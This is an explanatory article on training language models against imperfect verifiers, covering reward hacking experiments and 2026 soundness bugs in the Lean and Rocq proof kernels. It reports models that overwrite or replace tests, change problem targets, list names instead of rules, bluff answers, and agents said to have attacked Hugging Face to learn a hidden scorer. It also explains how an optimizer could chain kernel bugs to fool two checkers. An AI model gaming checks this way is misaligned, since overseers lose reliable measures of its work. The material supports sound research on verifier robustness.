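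But real verifiers often make the same mistake every time. Cai and colleagues cite earlier tests in which language models acting as judges accepted between 35 and 66.8 percent of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A model can learn to write that phrase. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors that depend on an answer's content violate their assumption, though in their experiments the corrections still helped when the assumption didn't hold.

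### What a KL penalty does

In RLVR, developers can also apply the KL penalty that they use with reward models. They maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that this amounts to steering the model towards a particular target distribution. In that distribution, each output's probability is its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

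With pass/fail rewards, every passing output gets the same multiplier, e^(1/β). If the original model passes one time in 100, the target passes about 7 percent of the time with β = 0.5, 60 percent with β = 0.2 and 99.6 percent with β = 0.1. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks towards zero, the target approaches the original model conditioned on passing. Sampling from the original model until an output passes gives the same distribution.

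At that target, the limit on selection holds again. In the three-output example, 60 percent of passing outputs would be wrong for every value of β, instead of the share rising to 81 percent. The penalty prevents this drift but does not lower the 60 percent, because it does not distinguish wrong passing outputs from correct ones.

Moya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the training process itself. If training starts at the original model, the divergence cannot exceed the gain in the pass rate divided by β. This limits how much the share of accepted errors can change, but the share can still rise or fall. If the model has learned to prefer correct outputs more strongly than the original did, the penalty can do harm by pulling it back toward the original.

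The argument so far assumes that the model can represent any distribution, but a real network can't, so training has to settle for the nearest distribution to the target that the network can represent. Dymetman uses an example with five outputs, three of them valid, to show why training with a weak penalty can then lead to a poor choice. One candidate model is valid 93 percent of the time and keeps nearly the original balance among valid outputs. Another is valid 98 percent of the time but gives a single output in 88 percent of cases. His numbers imply that the second model scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064, because its five extra points of validity then outweigh its larger penalty. A weak penalty can therefore leave the model concentrated on a few passing outputs, which it would prevent if the model could reach its target. If the network can produce accepted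 errors reliably more easily than correct answers, those few outputs may well be errors.

Many developers leave the penalty out. Dymetman reports that some recent work considers it too conservative for models that reason at length, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows recent practice in setting β to zero.

### Audits that supply the missing labels

Moya and colleagues propose audits that determine whether an accepted answer is correct. Each audit rules out every possible labelling that disagrees with its result. Developers can then estimate which change to the model would make the errors found by audits less likely, and add it to the ordinary update.

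A correction that makes accepted errors less likely can also make correct answers less likely, since the same parameters produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would affect the total pass rate, a step they call projection. The pass rate then rises as fast as it would without the correction, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

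They prove that the wrong share falls if the audits cover every error the model produces and the correction is stronger than the combined pull of hack bias and leakage. If the correction stays strong enough throughout training, the initial wrong share decays exponentially, leaving at most an amount proportional to the pull towards errors divided by the strength of the correction.

Developers can estimate how many accepted answers are wrong by auditing a random sample. If each accepted answer has a one in four chance of an audit, counting each error found four times gives the right total on average. Any single estimate may be far off, and the guarantee doesn't cover answers that have no chance of an audit.

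Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt contained six digits and a lookup table for replacing each digit with a pair, so the right answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted copies of the hint even though they were wrong. After initial training on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the model went through 20 rounds of GRPO, writing 320 answers in all. The table gives average results on test prompts over five runs.

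| Training | Correct | Accepted errors | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| GRPO with all accepted answers audited, no projection | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| GRPO with all accepted answers audited, with projection | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| GRPO with a quarter audited, no projection | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |
| GRPO with a quarter audited, with projection | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |

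Without audits, the pass rate reached 99.4 percent while the model almost stopped giving correct answers. With projection and a quarter of accepted answers audited, about 72 labels per run were enough to raise correctness to 95 percent. Projection helped mainly early on and didn't improve the final results. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness was 85 percent with it and 66 percent without it.

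This setting favoured audits because there was one obvious way to cheat, which Moya and colleagues had put into every prompt, and the audit labels were always right. A larger model trained for longer on varied tasks could find many different errors that pass the check, and a small sample of audits would be less likely to include each of them. The experiment shows that a few dozen true labels can reverse the drift, but not how many a frontier model would need.

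The audits also need a more accurate check than the verifier. For code, this could be a slower check, such as running many thousands of extra tests on a sample of the programs that pass the ordinary suite. If people do the auditing and also accept an error, they label it "correct", and the correction then doesn't stop it from spreading along with the right answers.

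## Experiments with verifiers that have gaps

Under the formulas, errors that the check accepts can spread or die out during training, depending on the error and the model. To see which happens in practice, researchers have built training tasks where they know both what the check accepts and what is right.

### Listing names instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The obvious check is to apply the answer to the trains in the puzzle and compare the results with the labels. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains passes this check, although it contains no rule.

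To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues run a second check. They give the trains and cars new names, keep their colours and other properties, and apply the answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer refer to anything. An answer that passes the label check but fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The researchers tested the models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, with one attempt at each puzzle. The models without RLVR training, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, never took a shortcut. The RLVR-trained models took 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini's count rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as the researchers raised its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works before it answers. The table covers the hardest 250 puzzles, and its last column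 is the sum of the two before it.

| Model | Found a rule | Took a shortcut | Would pass a label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Anyone who relied on the label check would rank GPT-5-nano, which found almost no rules, well above GPT-5, which found half of them.

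Some shortcuts were hard to spot. GPT-5 once wrote an answer in the form of a general rule, but the rule named particular cars instead of describing them. It said that a train goes east if it has any one of those cars.

The comparison between models has weaknesses as evidence. GPT-5-nano alone took about three quarters of the shortcuts. Two Olmo 3 models took none despite their RLVR training, although Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, took 13. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, because the company hasn't published the details. The models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

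Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence by training two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the label check and the other by the renamed check. In the first run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the second run, the two scores stayed together throughout. This is a single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in which check gave the reward.

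### Changing the test instead of passing it

In the train puzzles, the model can't change the check. Coding agents often can, because they work in the same folder as the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) reproduces this situation with an arithmetic game. The model gets some numbers and a target, and has to reach the target using each number once. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 37, one solution is 5 × 8 − 3. The model writes its solution in one program file, and a second file tests it. Since the model may edit both, it can cheat by changing the target or replacing the test with one that always passes. The reward depends only on the test, but the researchers also check every solution against the original problem.

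They first trained eight models on the game with RLVR. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test, including the cheating ones, which made up about 1.2 percent of the data. The models still almost never cheated afterwards. But once RLVR began, cheating rose sharply within 100 steps in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and peaked at 80 to 90 percent of attempts. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96 percent of problems. Some models switched from correct solutions to cheating. Llama 3.1 8B went through the same fine-tuning but almost never cheated,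 so a few bad examples don't have the same effect on every model.

The proportion of bad examples in the training data can also affect how much or how quickly a model learns to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5, 10 or 20 percent cheated. After RLVR, the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent with the 5 percent set and at roughly 50 percent with the other two. The rate for Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80 percent with all three sets, but more slowly with the 5 percent set.

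The two models that Khalifa and colleagues examined most closely cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen examples of cheating, nearly always replaced the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen none, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular way to cheat. But the models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't show whether the examples caused the difference.

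Models may also look for a scorer they can't see. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation which found that OpenAI agents had attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test that July. It found that they apparently did so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### Test suites with accidental holes

Khalifa and colleagues added their loophole on purpose, but most real test suites have unintended gaps. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems that developers use for RLVR, has about three tests per problem, and a wrong program that passes them earns the reward every time the model produces it.

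Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how training against a verifier with gaps affects a model. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, and five used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps, and the two groups differed in nothing else. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the size of difference that would count before collecting the data.

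The weak tests did almost no measurable harm. On new problems, the models trained with the stricter tests scored 0.2 percentage points higher than those trained with the original tests. Zhang's upper bound on the true difference was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. The original tests inflated the reward during training by about 8.4 points, but the share of rewarded programs that were wrong was already at its long-run level in the first few steps. It didn't grow even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The model was already writing the same wrong programs before RLVR. Two other model families gave similar results.

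Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stricter tests rejected and confirmed that about 48 percent were wrong. Some were rejected because of problems with the tests rather than errors in the programs. Zhang limits the finding to small models and short training runs, and leaves open whether accepted errors would start to grow with larger models or longer runs.

### Checks that cover part of the task

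Some checks are accurate but cover only part of the task. Users often combine a request with a condition on the form of the answer, and a program can check the condition but not the quality of the answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) describe a case where DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It met the condition by replying with little more than the digits 0 to 4. Language models acting as judges gave that reply 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.3 for the same model's answer to the request without the condition.

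Training on the condition alone makes this more common. In five experiments with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average share of conditions met rose from 27 to 45 percent, while average answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. A language model rated the quality, and its ratings are also a proxy, but they fell in all five experiments.

Arunkumar and colleagues could measure the quality of their model's explanations exactly, because the access-control policies it explains use ten features of a request, such as the user's role and the destination. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out which features decided each case. The model's explanation lists features as responsible for the decision, and an exact score rewards listing the right ones and no others.

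Training on the exact score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87 on policies the model had never seen. The researchers then replaced the exact score with a common substitute, which tests whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. Naming nearly all the features always passes this test, and the model learned to do so. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three had decided the case. The model scored 0.94 on the substitute, but its exact score fell to 0.67, lower than before training. Another substitute, which rewarded including the right features but didn't penalize extra ones, also led the model to name unnecessary features.

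Results stayed close to those of exact scoring with two other flawed checks, one that confused closely related features and one in which a language model read the explanations and judged which features they named.

Before training anything, Arunkumar and colleagues could predict which flaws would do harm. They wrote test explanations of known quality and counted how often each check preferred the worse of two. The check that looked only at the decision got 50 percent of comparisons wrong, no better than chance, and the first padding-prone check got 21 percent wrong. The researchers also recorded whether each check tended to score explanations too high or too low. At the same rate of wrong preferences, checks that scored too high did more harm. In ten repetitions with other models and training setups, the first padding-prone check did harm every time, although in three the harm was within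 the range of chance. The amount of harm varied, and five planned attempts to explain the variation failed.

### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can still work well when the verifier makes some mistakes. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and deliberately reversed some of the verdicts. With up to 20 percent reversed, the model's average score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of its score with correct verdicts. With 30 percent reversed it was about two points lower, and with 40 percent it dropped substantially. These estimates are uncertain, and at 20 percent the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

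The result depends on how the errors arise. Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on whole groups of answers to the same problem, and drew new errors each time the problem came up. Because GRPO compares the answers within a group, reversing every verdict gives each answer exactly the opposite score. If this happens 20 percent of the time, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60 percent of full strength (80 minus 20). At 50 percent, the correct and reversed updates cancel out on average.

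Errors that affect single answers are harder to average out because they change which answers look best within a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 10 percent of whole groups, the best score fell only from 0.900 to 0.891. It fell to 0.864 when they reversed the verdicts on 10 percent of individual answers, and to 0.854 when they reversed 10 percent of individual test results.

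A model could not learn to cause any of these errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors triggered by something in the answer. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct check, accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 percent. Random errors mostly slowed learning. But when the check also accepted any answer containing a certain word, the models learned to use that word.

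The effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and then did the arithmetic much as before. Nearly every answer now passed the check, whether right or wrong, so learning stalled. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like a computer program and then made up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that accuracy ended at 64 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 86 percent for a correct check. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a trigger does the most damage when the model already uses it often and the answers that contain it are worse than average.

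A verifier's error rate at the start of training doesn't predict the outcome. In one experiment, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. In another, it accepted them only on one side, which halved the number of wrong answers it accepted. The stricter verifier led to worse results, apparently because it taught the models to answer consistently too high or too low.

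Rejecting right answers is less dangerous than accepting wrong ones, even when it happens almost all the time. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and Olmo 3 learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that even the average reward at the start can be misleading. The model has to say whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. If it doesn't, the model can prove this by listing everything that does follow, and a program can check the list. The model also gets a reward for an unproved "yes", so it can always get a reward by answering "yes". In one experiment, the reward for a valid list was about 1.23 times the reward for an unproved "yes", but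 the model's lists were valid 77 percent of the time, so an honest attempt earned slightly less on average than an unproved "yes".

In four training runs, the model started to bluff and then recovered, and by the end it gave the honest answer on 68 to 85 percent of the problems where "no" was correct. In four other runs, the reward ignored the list and instead rewarded honest attempts at random 77 percent of the time. All four ended in bluffing. The average reward was the same at the start in both sets of runs, but it rose as the lists improved only when they were really checked. A higher reward for valid lists kept the model honest even from a worse starting point. But in a similar experiment on finding bugs, when the honest answer earned three times as much reward as the bluff on average, two models called about half of all correct programs faulty.

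### Errors that work on one problem or on all of them

Gupta and Joshi think that distinguishing random errors from errors a model can learn to trigger resolves most of the disagreement. Random errors don't reward any particular behaviour for long, but a model that learns to trigger an error is rewarded every time it does so.

Whether errors are consistent doesn't fully explain how much damage they do. Random errors can still be very harmful. In one study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed the verdicts on 30 percent of questions. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment earned a reward every time, yet their share didn't grow, even though a rule based only on consistency would have predicted trouble.

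*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation based on how many problems accept the same wrong answer. It uses a tiny network that multiplies single digits and a check that accepts the right product and one wrong answer for each of 64 problems. In some runs each problem has its own wrong answer, and in others many problems share one. The check accepts the same number of errors in every case.

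Suppose the check accepts both 56 and 11 for 7 × 8 but rejects 11 on every other problem. Whenever the model answers 11 on one of those other problems, training makes 11 less likely there. The same parameters handle all the problems, so 11 also becomes less likely for 7 × 8. If the check accepts 11 on most problems, training instead makes 11 more likely overall, and the wrong answer spreads. By this argument, the error grows only if the share of problems where the check accepts the wrong answer exceeds roughly the model's overall pass rate, although this threshold relies on simplifying assumptions that the real network doesn't meet.

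Before training, about 13 percent of the answers that passed were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5 percent when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, but the average after training was 16 percent when the same wrong answer passed on all 64. Giving each problem its own set of parameters removed this pattern, which supports the explanation.

The upper figure is unstable because it averages ten runs that ended anywhere from 2 to 56 percent, half of them below the starting level. With larger training steps, the share of accepted answers that were wrong but worked on every problem rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. Even larger steps also made wrong answers that worked on only one problem more common.

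This account fits the other experiments fairly well. Naming the trains works on every train puzzle, and replacing the test works on every round of the arithmetic game. A wrong MBPP program usually passes the tests for only one problem, so repeating it on other problems would usually fail. Li and colleagues propose the account as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it on a full-sized language model.

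A model's behaviour before RLVR also matters. Zhang's models wrote the wrong programs from the start, and most of Khalifa and colleagues' models cheated only after seeing examples. In both cases, training selected among behaviours the model already had. But two of Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat with no examples, so keeping such examples out of the data doesn't guarantee that a model won't learn to cheat. The evidence is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used one from the Qwen family.

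### What repairs achieve

The check with renaming closed the gap in the train puzzles almost completely, but it may not catch every shortcut. An answer could describe each eastbound train by its full set of cars and colours, which would still pass after the renaming without giving a useful rule. Testing it on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would expose the shortcut.

Developers can also attack a check before any model trains against it, a technique known as fuzzing. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated many kinds of wrong answers, ran them through deliberately flawed checks, and then added safeguards one at a time. One check was for tool calls, short structured messages that a model sends to another program. The table shows how many of 500 wrong messages this check accepted as Ray added safeguards.

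| Safeguard added | Wrong messages accepted |
|---|---|
| None beyond required fields | 437 |
| Right tool | 374 |
| Right values | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No repeated fields | 62 |
| No text around the message | 0 |

For arithmetic, a check that took the first number in the answer accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring the model to mark its final answer reduced that to 28, and a strict comparison of the numbers reduced it to zero. The flaws were also easy to find without seeing the code. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search over prepared answers fooled the flawed arithmetic check within two tries.

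Ray wrote the flawed checks, the attacks and the strict checks, and trained no language model. A score of zero therefore means only that none of Ray's own attacks worked. Ray also tested math-verify, a widely available answer checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but not as the model's final answer. A stricter program accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the test, while math-verify could read 90.

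Developers can reduce accepted errors by improving the test suites. Zhang showed that they can find the weak suites by sampling only 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counting those that pass the original tests but fail stricter ones. This count largely predicted, before training, where training would reward wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removes about half of those rewards. In Zhang's experiment, repairing suites made the reward more accurate but hardly improved the model. Writing new tests can also introduce new errors. In another audit that the survey covers, tests written by a language model were defective 62 percent of the time and rejected the correct solution.

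Statistical correction for noise helps with a narrower class of errors. Cai and colleagues' version needs only the rate at which the check rejects right answers, which it estimates during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the errors depended on the format of the answer, the correction raised accuracy from 20 to 31 percent. With real checkers, it raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The correction failed when the errors came from an answer key filled with the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. Nobody has tested it against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

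Occasional access to a correct check works better against those. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty check with a correct one on every tenth step, and this prevented most of the loss when learning had stalled. Where accuracy had collapsed, they needed the correct check on every second step. In most cases the model still learned to use the trigger, but it also learned to do the arithmetic properly.

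If no correct check exists, developers can try to keep answers close to what the model would have written anyway. Yoon and colleagues measure how likely an answer would be if the user had made the request without the condition. They give a small bonus to answers whose likelihood is in a normal range and no reward to suspiciously likely answers, which are often repetitive. Models trained this way met 35 percent of conditions, compared with 27 percent before training and 45 percent with the condition check alone, and answer quality stayed at about 4.6 out of 10. The method gives up some of the score on the part of the task the program can check to protect the part it can't.

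*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a learned reward that favours answers resembling a set of examples. On Countdown-Code, where 10 percent of those examples cheated, the model rarely cheated and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true score. According to the paper, this depends on the examples showing good behaviour.

Developers with limited time have to choose which gaps to close. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the same check. Both removed the same number of accepted errors, but the models' true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 percentage points. The researchers recommend first closing the gaps that let through wrong answers the model already gives on many different problems.

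## When the proof checker itself is wrong

The most damaging errors a proof checker can accept are those that can be reused on many problems. A single bug in a proof assistant's kernel can let through an error that works on every problem.

### From tactics to the kernel

People and AI models usually write formal proofs as tactics, which are short commands. The proof assistant turns these into a proof term, a full record of every logical step, and the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic may produce a bad term but can't make the kernel accept it.

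Rocq, formerly called Coq, works in much the same way. A reply in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* explains that tactics may contain bugs without endangering soundness as long as they don't corrupt the computer's memory. If they do, the kernel's result can't be trusted.

Proof assistants include a statement called False, which should have no proof. If a bug lets somebody prove it, every other statement becomes provable too. To see why, suppose that P and "not P" both have proofs. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q. Since P is also false, Q must be true. Q could be an unsolved conjecture, the negation of that conjecture, or a claim that a program never leaks data.

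A model in training that came across such a bug could earn a reward on every problem, including problems whose statements are false.

### Proofs of False in 2026

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he attributes the change in 2026 to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs.

In March, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 and tips from experts to search several proof checkers for such bugs. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda (an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust), one in lean4lean (a Lean kernel written in Lean), and none in Lean's official kernel.

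On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect Comparator, which keeps untrusted code out of the process that decides whether to accept a proof.

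Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no placeholder for a missing step, and the official kernel accepted it.

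On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel builds helper types when it processes certain complicated data types. In doing so, it dropped some unused parts of the original definition without checking them, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Lean's ordinary front end catches such expressions, so only a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel could exploit the gap. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements.

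According to The Lean Language Reference, the July bug worked even under Comparator. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report and released it the same day.

The disproof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. That kernel did check the place that the official one skipped, but the old version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept certain expressions, and the disproof put one of them in that place. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner hypothesizes that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

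*Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, lists twelve changes to the kernel. It describes five as fixes for soundness problems, including the two from July, and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof pass Comparator if it ran only the official kernel.

The release of September 14 closed three more routes to False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Lean's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the causes:

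- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made some answers depend on the order of the questions.
- When the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the answer as "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and this turned off a safeguard.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean programs run, could overflow and corrupt that memory.

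All three require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources but not to mathematicians who check only their own work.

### Bugs in the code around the kernel

Lean can also accept a false proof when its kernel has made no mistake. The security firm Trail of Bits found an example while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. Lean has a mathematical definition of this function for proofs and a faster compiled version, and the two gave different results for certain extreme inputs. Combining the two results produced a contradiction, which Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses to "prove" the theorem in a few lines.

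The firm stresses that this was not a kernel soundness bug. A proof can use the results of compiled code only by adding an axiom that the compiled code is right. That axiom appears when a user lists what the proof depends on. Comparator, which normally allows only Lean's three standard axioms, would reject the proof.

Other cases are harder to classify because the kernel could have failed even if its own code were correct. The September counter bug was in the runtime, but the official kernel depends on the runtime, so the bug could produce a false proof without any extra axiom. The same release requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

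### What a second kernel adds

In the Lean manual, the developers recommend using an outside kernel alongside Comparator in high-risk situations, such as those involving unaligned AI or proof competitions with large prizes. But Comparator doesn't require one, and Lean's sample configuration has the outside kernel nanoda switched off.

After the Collatz episode, de Moura defended independent checking. He argued that it still worked as long as users kept both kernels up to date, because fooling both had required a different bug in each. The evidence from the four bugs that could have mattered most is mixed.

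| Bug | Date of fix | What happened with other kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of some data types | July 28 | nanoda didn't have this bug, but an old version had another that the same proof exploited; lean4lean shared the bug |
| Answers that depended on earlier comparisons | September 14 | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| A doubtful case treated as "no" | September 14 | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably didn't have the bug |
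| An overflowing counter in the runtime | September 14 | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime didn't have the bug |

A second kernel protects very well against accidents. If one attempt in 10,000 happens to trigger a bug in the first kernel, and one in 10,000 independently triggers a bug in the second, then only one in 100 million triggers both.

An optimizer can do better by looking for the bugs one at a time. It needs about 10,000 attempts to find the first and another 10,000 to find the second. If a single proof can trigger both, as Kumar's did, the optimizer then only has to combine them. The second kernel has roughly doubled the search, although it seemed to multiply it by 10,000. If no proof can trigger both, the two bugs can't get a false theorem past both kernels, however long the search continues.

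Developers can make this kind of search harder by giving the optimizer only one result, whether both kernels accepted a proof, so that it gets no signal when just one kernel accepts an invalid proof. But this does little against a model that can run the kernels itself or read their source code, which is public.

Kernels may also share bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is reasonable for kernels written separately, but lean4lean shared the July bug because its developers had carried over that part of the official kernel's design. Suppose each of two kernels has a 5 percent chance of containing a bug that a certain search could find. If these chances are independent, the chance that both kernels have such a bug is 0.25 percent. If the second has such a bug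 half the time when the first does, the chance is 2.5 percent, ten times as high.

The number of available checkers overstates the protection, because checkers that share code can share bugs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, had 36 of them by December 2026, according to Breitner. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes one that is a modified copy of another checker, nanoda. The copy rejected all 49 of the proofs that the arena expects a sound checker to reject, but both programs could still contain a bug that nobody has thought to test for.

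### How big the kernel should be

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. In *Why not just use Lean?* (2026), he also argues that they don't need to keep proof terms. He prefers the design that Robin Milner developed for an early system called LCF, in which a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's rules of inference can create. Tactics can combine these rules in any way but can't bypass them, so the proof doesn't have to be stored.

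Some systems in this tradition have very small kernels. HOL Light's is about 500 lines long and contains a few simple rules, which code outside the kernel uses to construct data types and recursive functions. An error in that code makes a construction fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel, by contrast, processes data type definitions itself. At least four of the twelve kernel changes in August concerned this feature, and a kernel without it could not have had the July 28 bug.

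A small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness, though. In his Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz disproof, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

Stored proofs also have an advantage when the author is an untrusted optimizer. In an LCF system, the proof is a program that calls the kernel, so rechecking it normally means running the author's code beside the kernel. The July 22 bug was dangerous only in that situation. A stored proof term is data rather than code, and anyone can check it with a program they choose. Stored proofs take up space, and Paulson (2022) notes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that Coq's users rely on many tricks to reduce this burden. The extra space seems worthwhile if we optimize hard only where results can be checked, and developers can write a small kernel that checks stored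 proofs. Lean's developers have moved in this direction by revising the logic to make checkers easier to write.

### Proving the checker correct

Breitner thinks the real fix is a checker with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness, and that more kernels and more testing are not enough. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports early progress, with proofs of correctness for parts of a kernel. The work led its developers to find and fix a soundness bug. In 2026 Breitner created con-leche, a fully verified checker for Lean proofs.

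On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude's help, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. He said it was far too long for any person to check, so whether to believe it depended almost entirely on the proof checkers.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported results the same day. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied only on the three standard axioms. Both nanoda and con-leche accepted the complete exported proof, which nanoda checked in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, but version 4.34.0 was the release that closed the three September routes to False. If 4.33.1 still had those bugs, the checks by nanoda and con-leche were especially important.

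The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Outside developers had also checked the proof with their own kernels, written in different programming languages.

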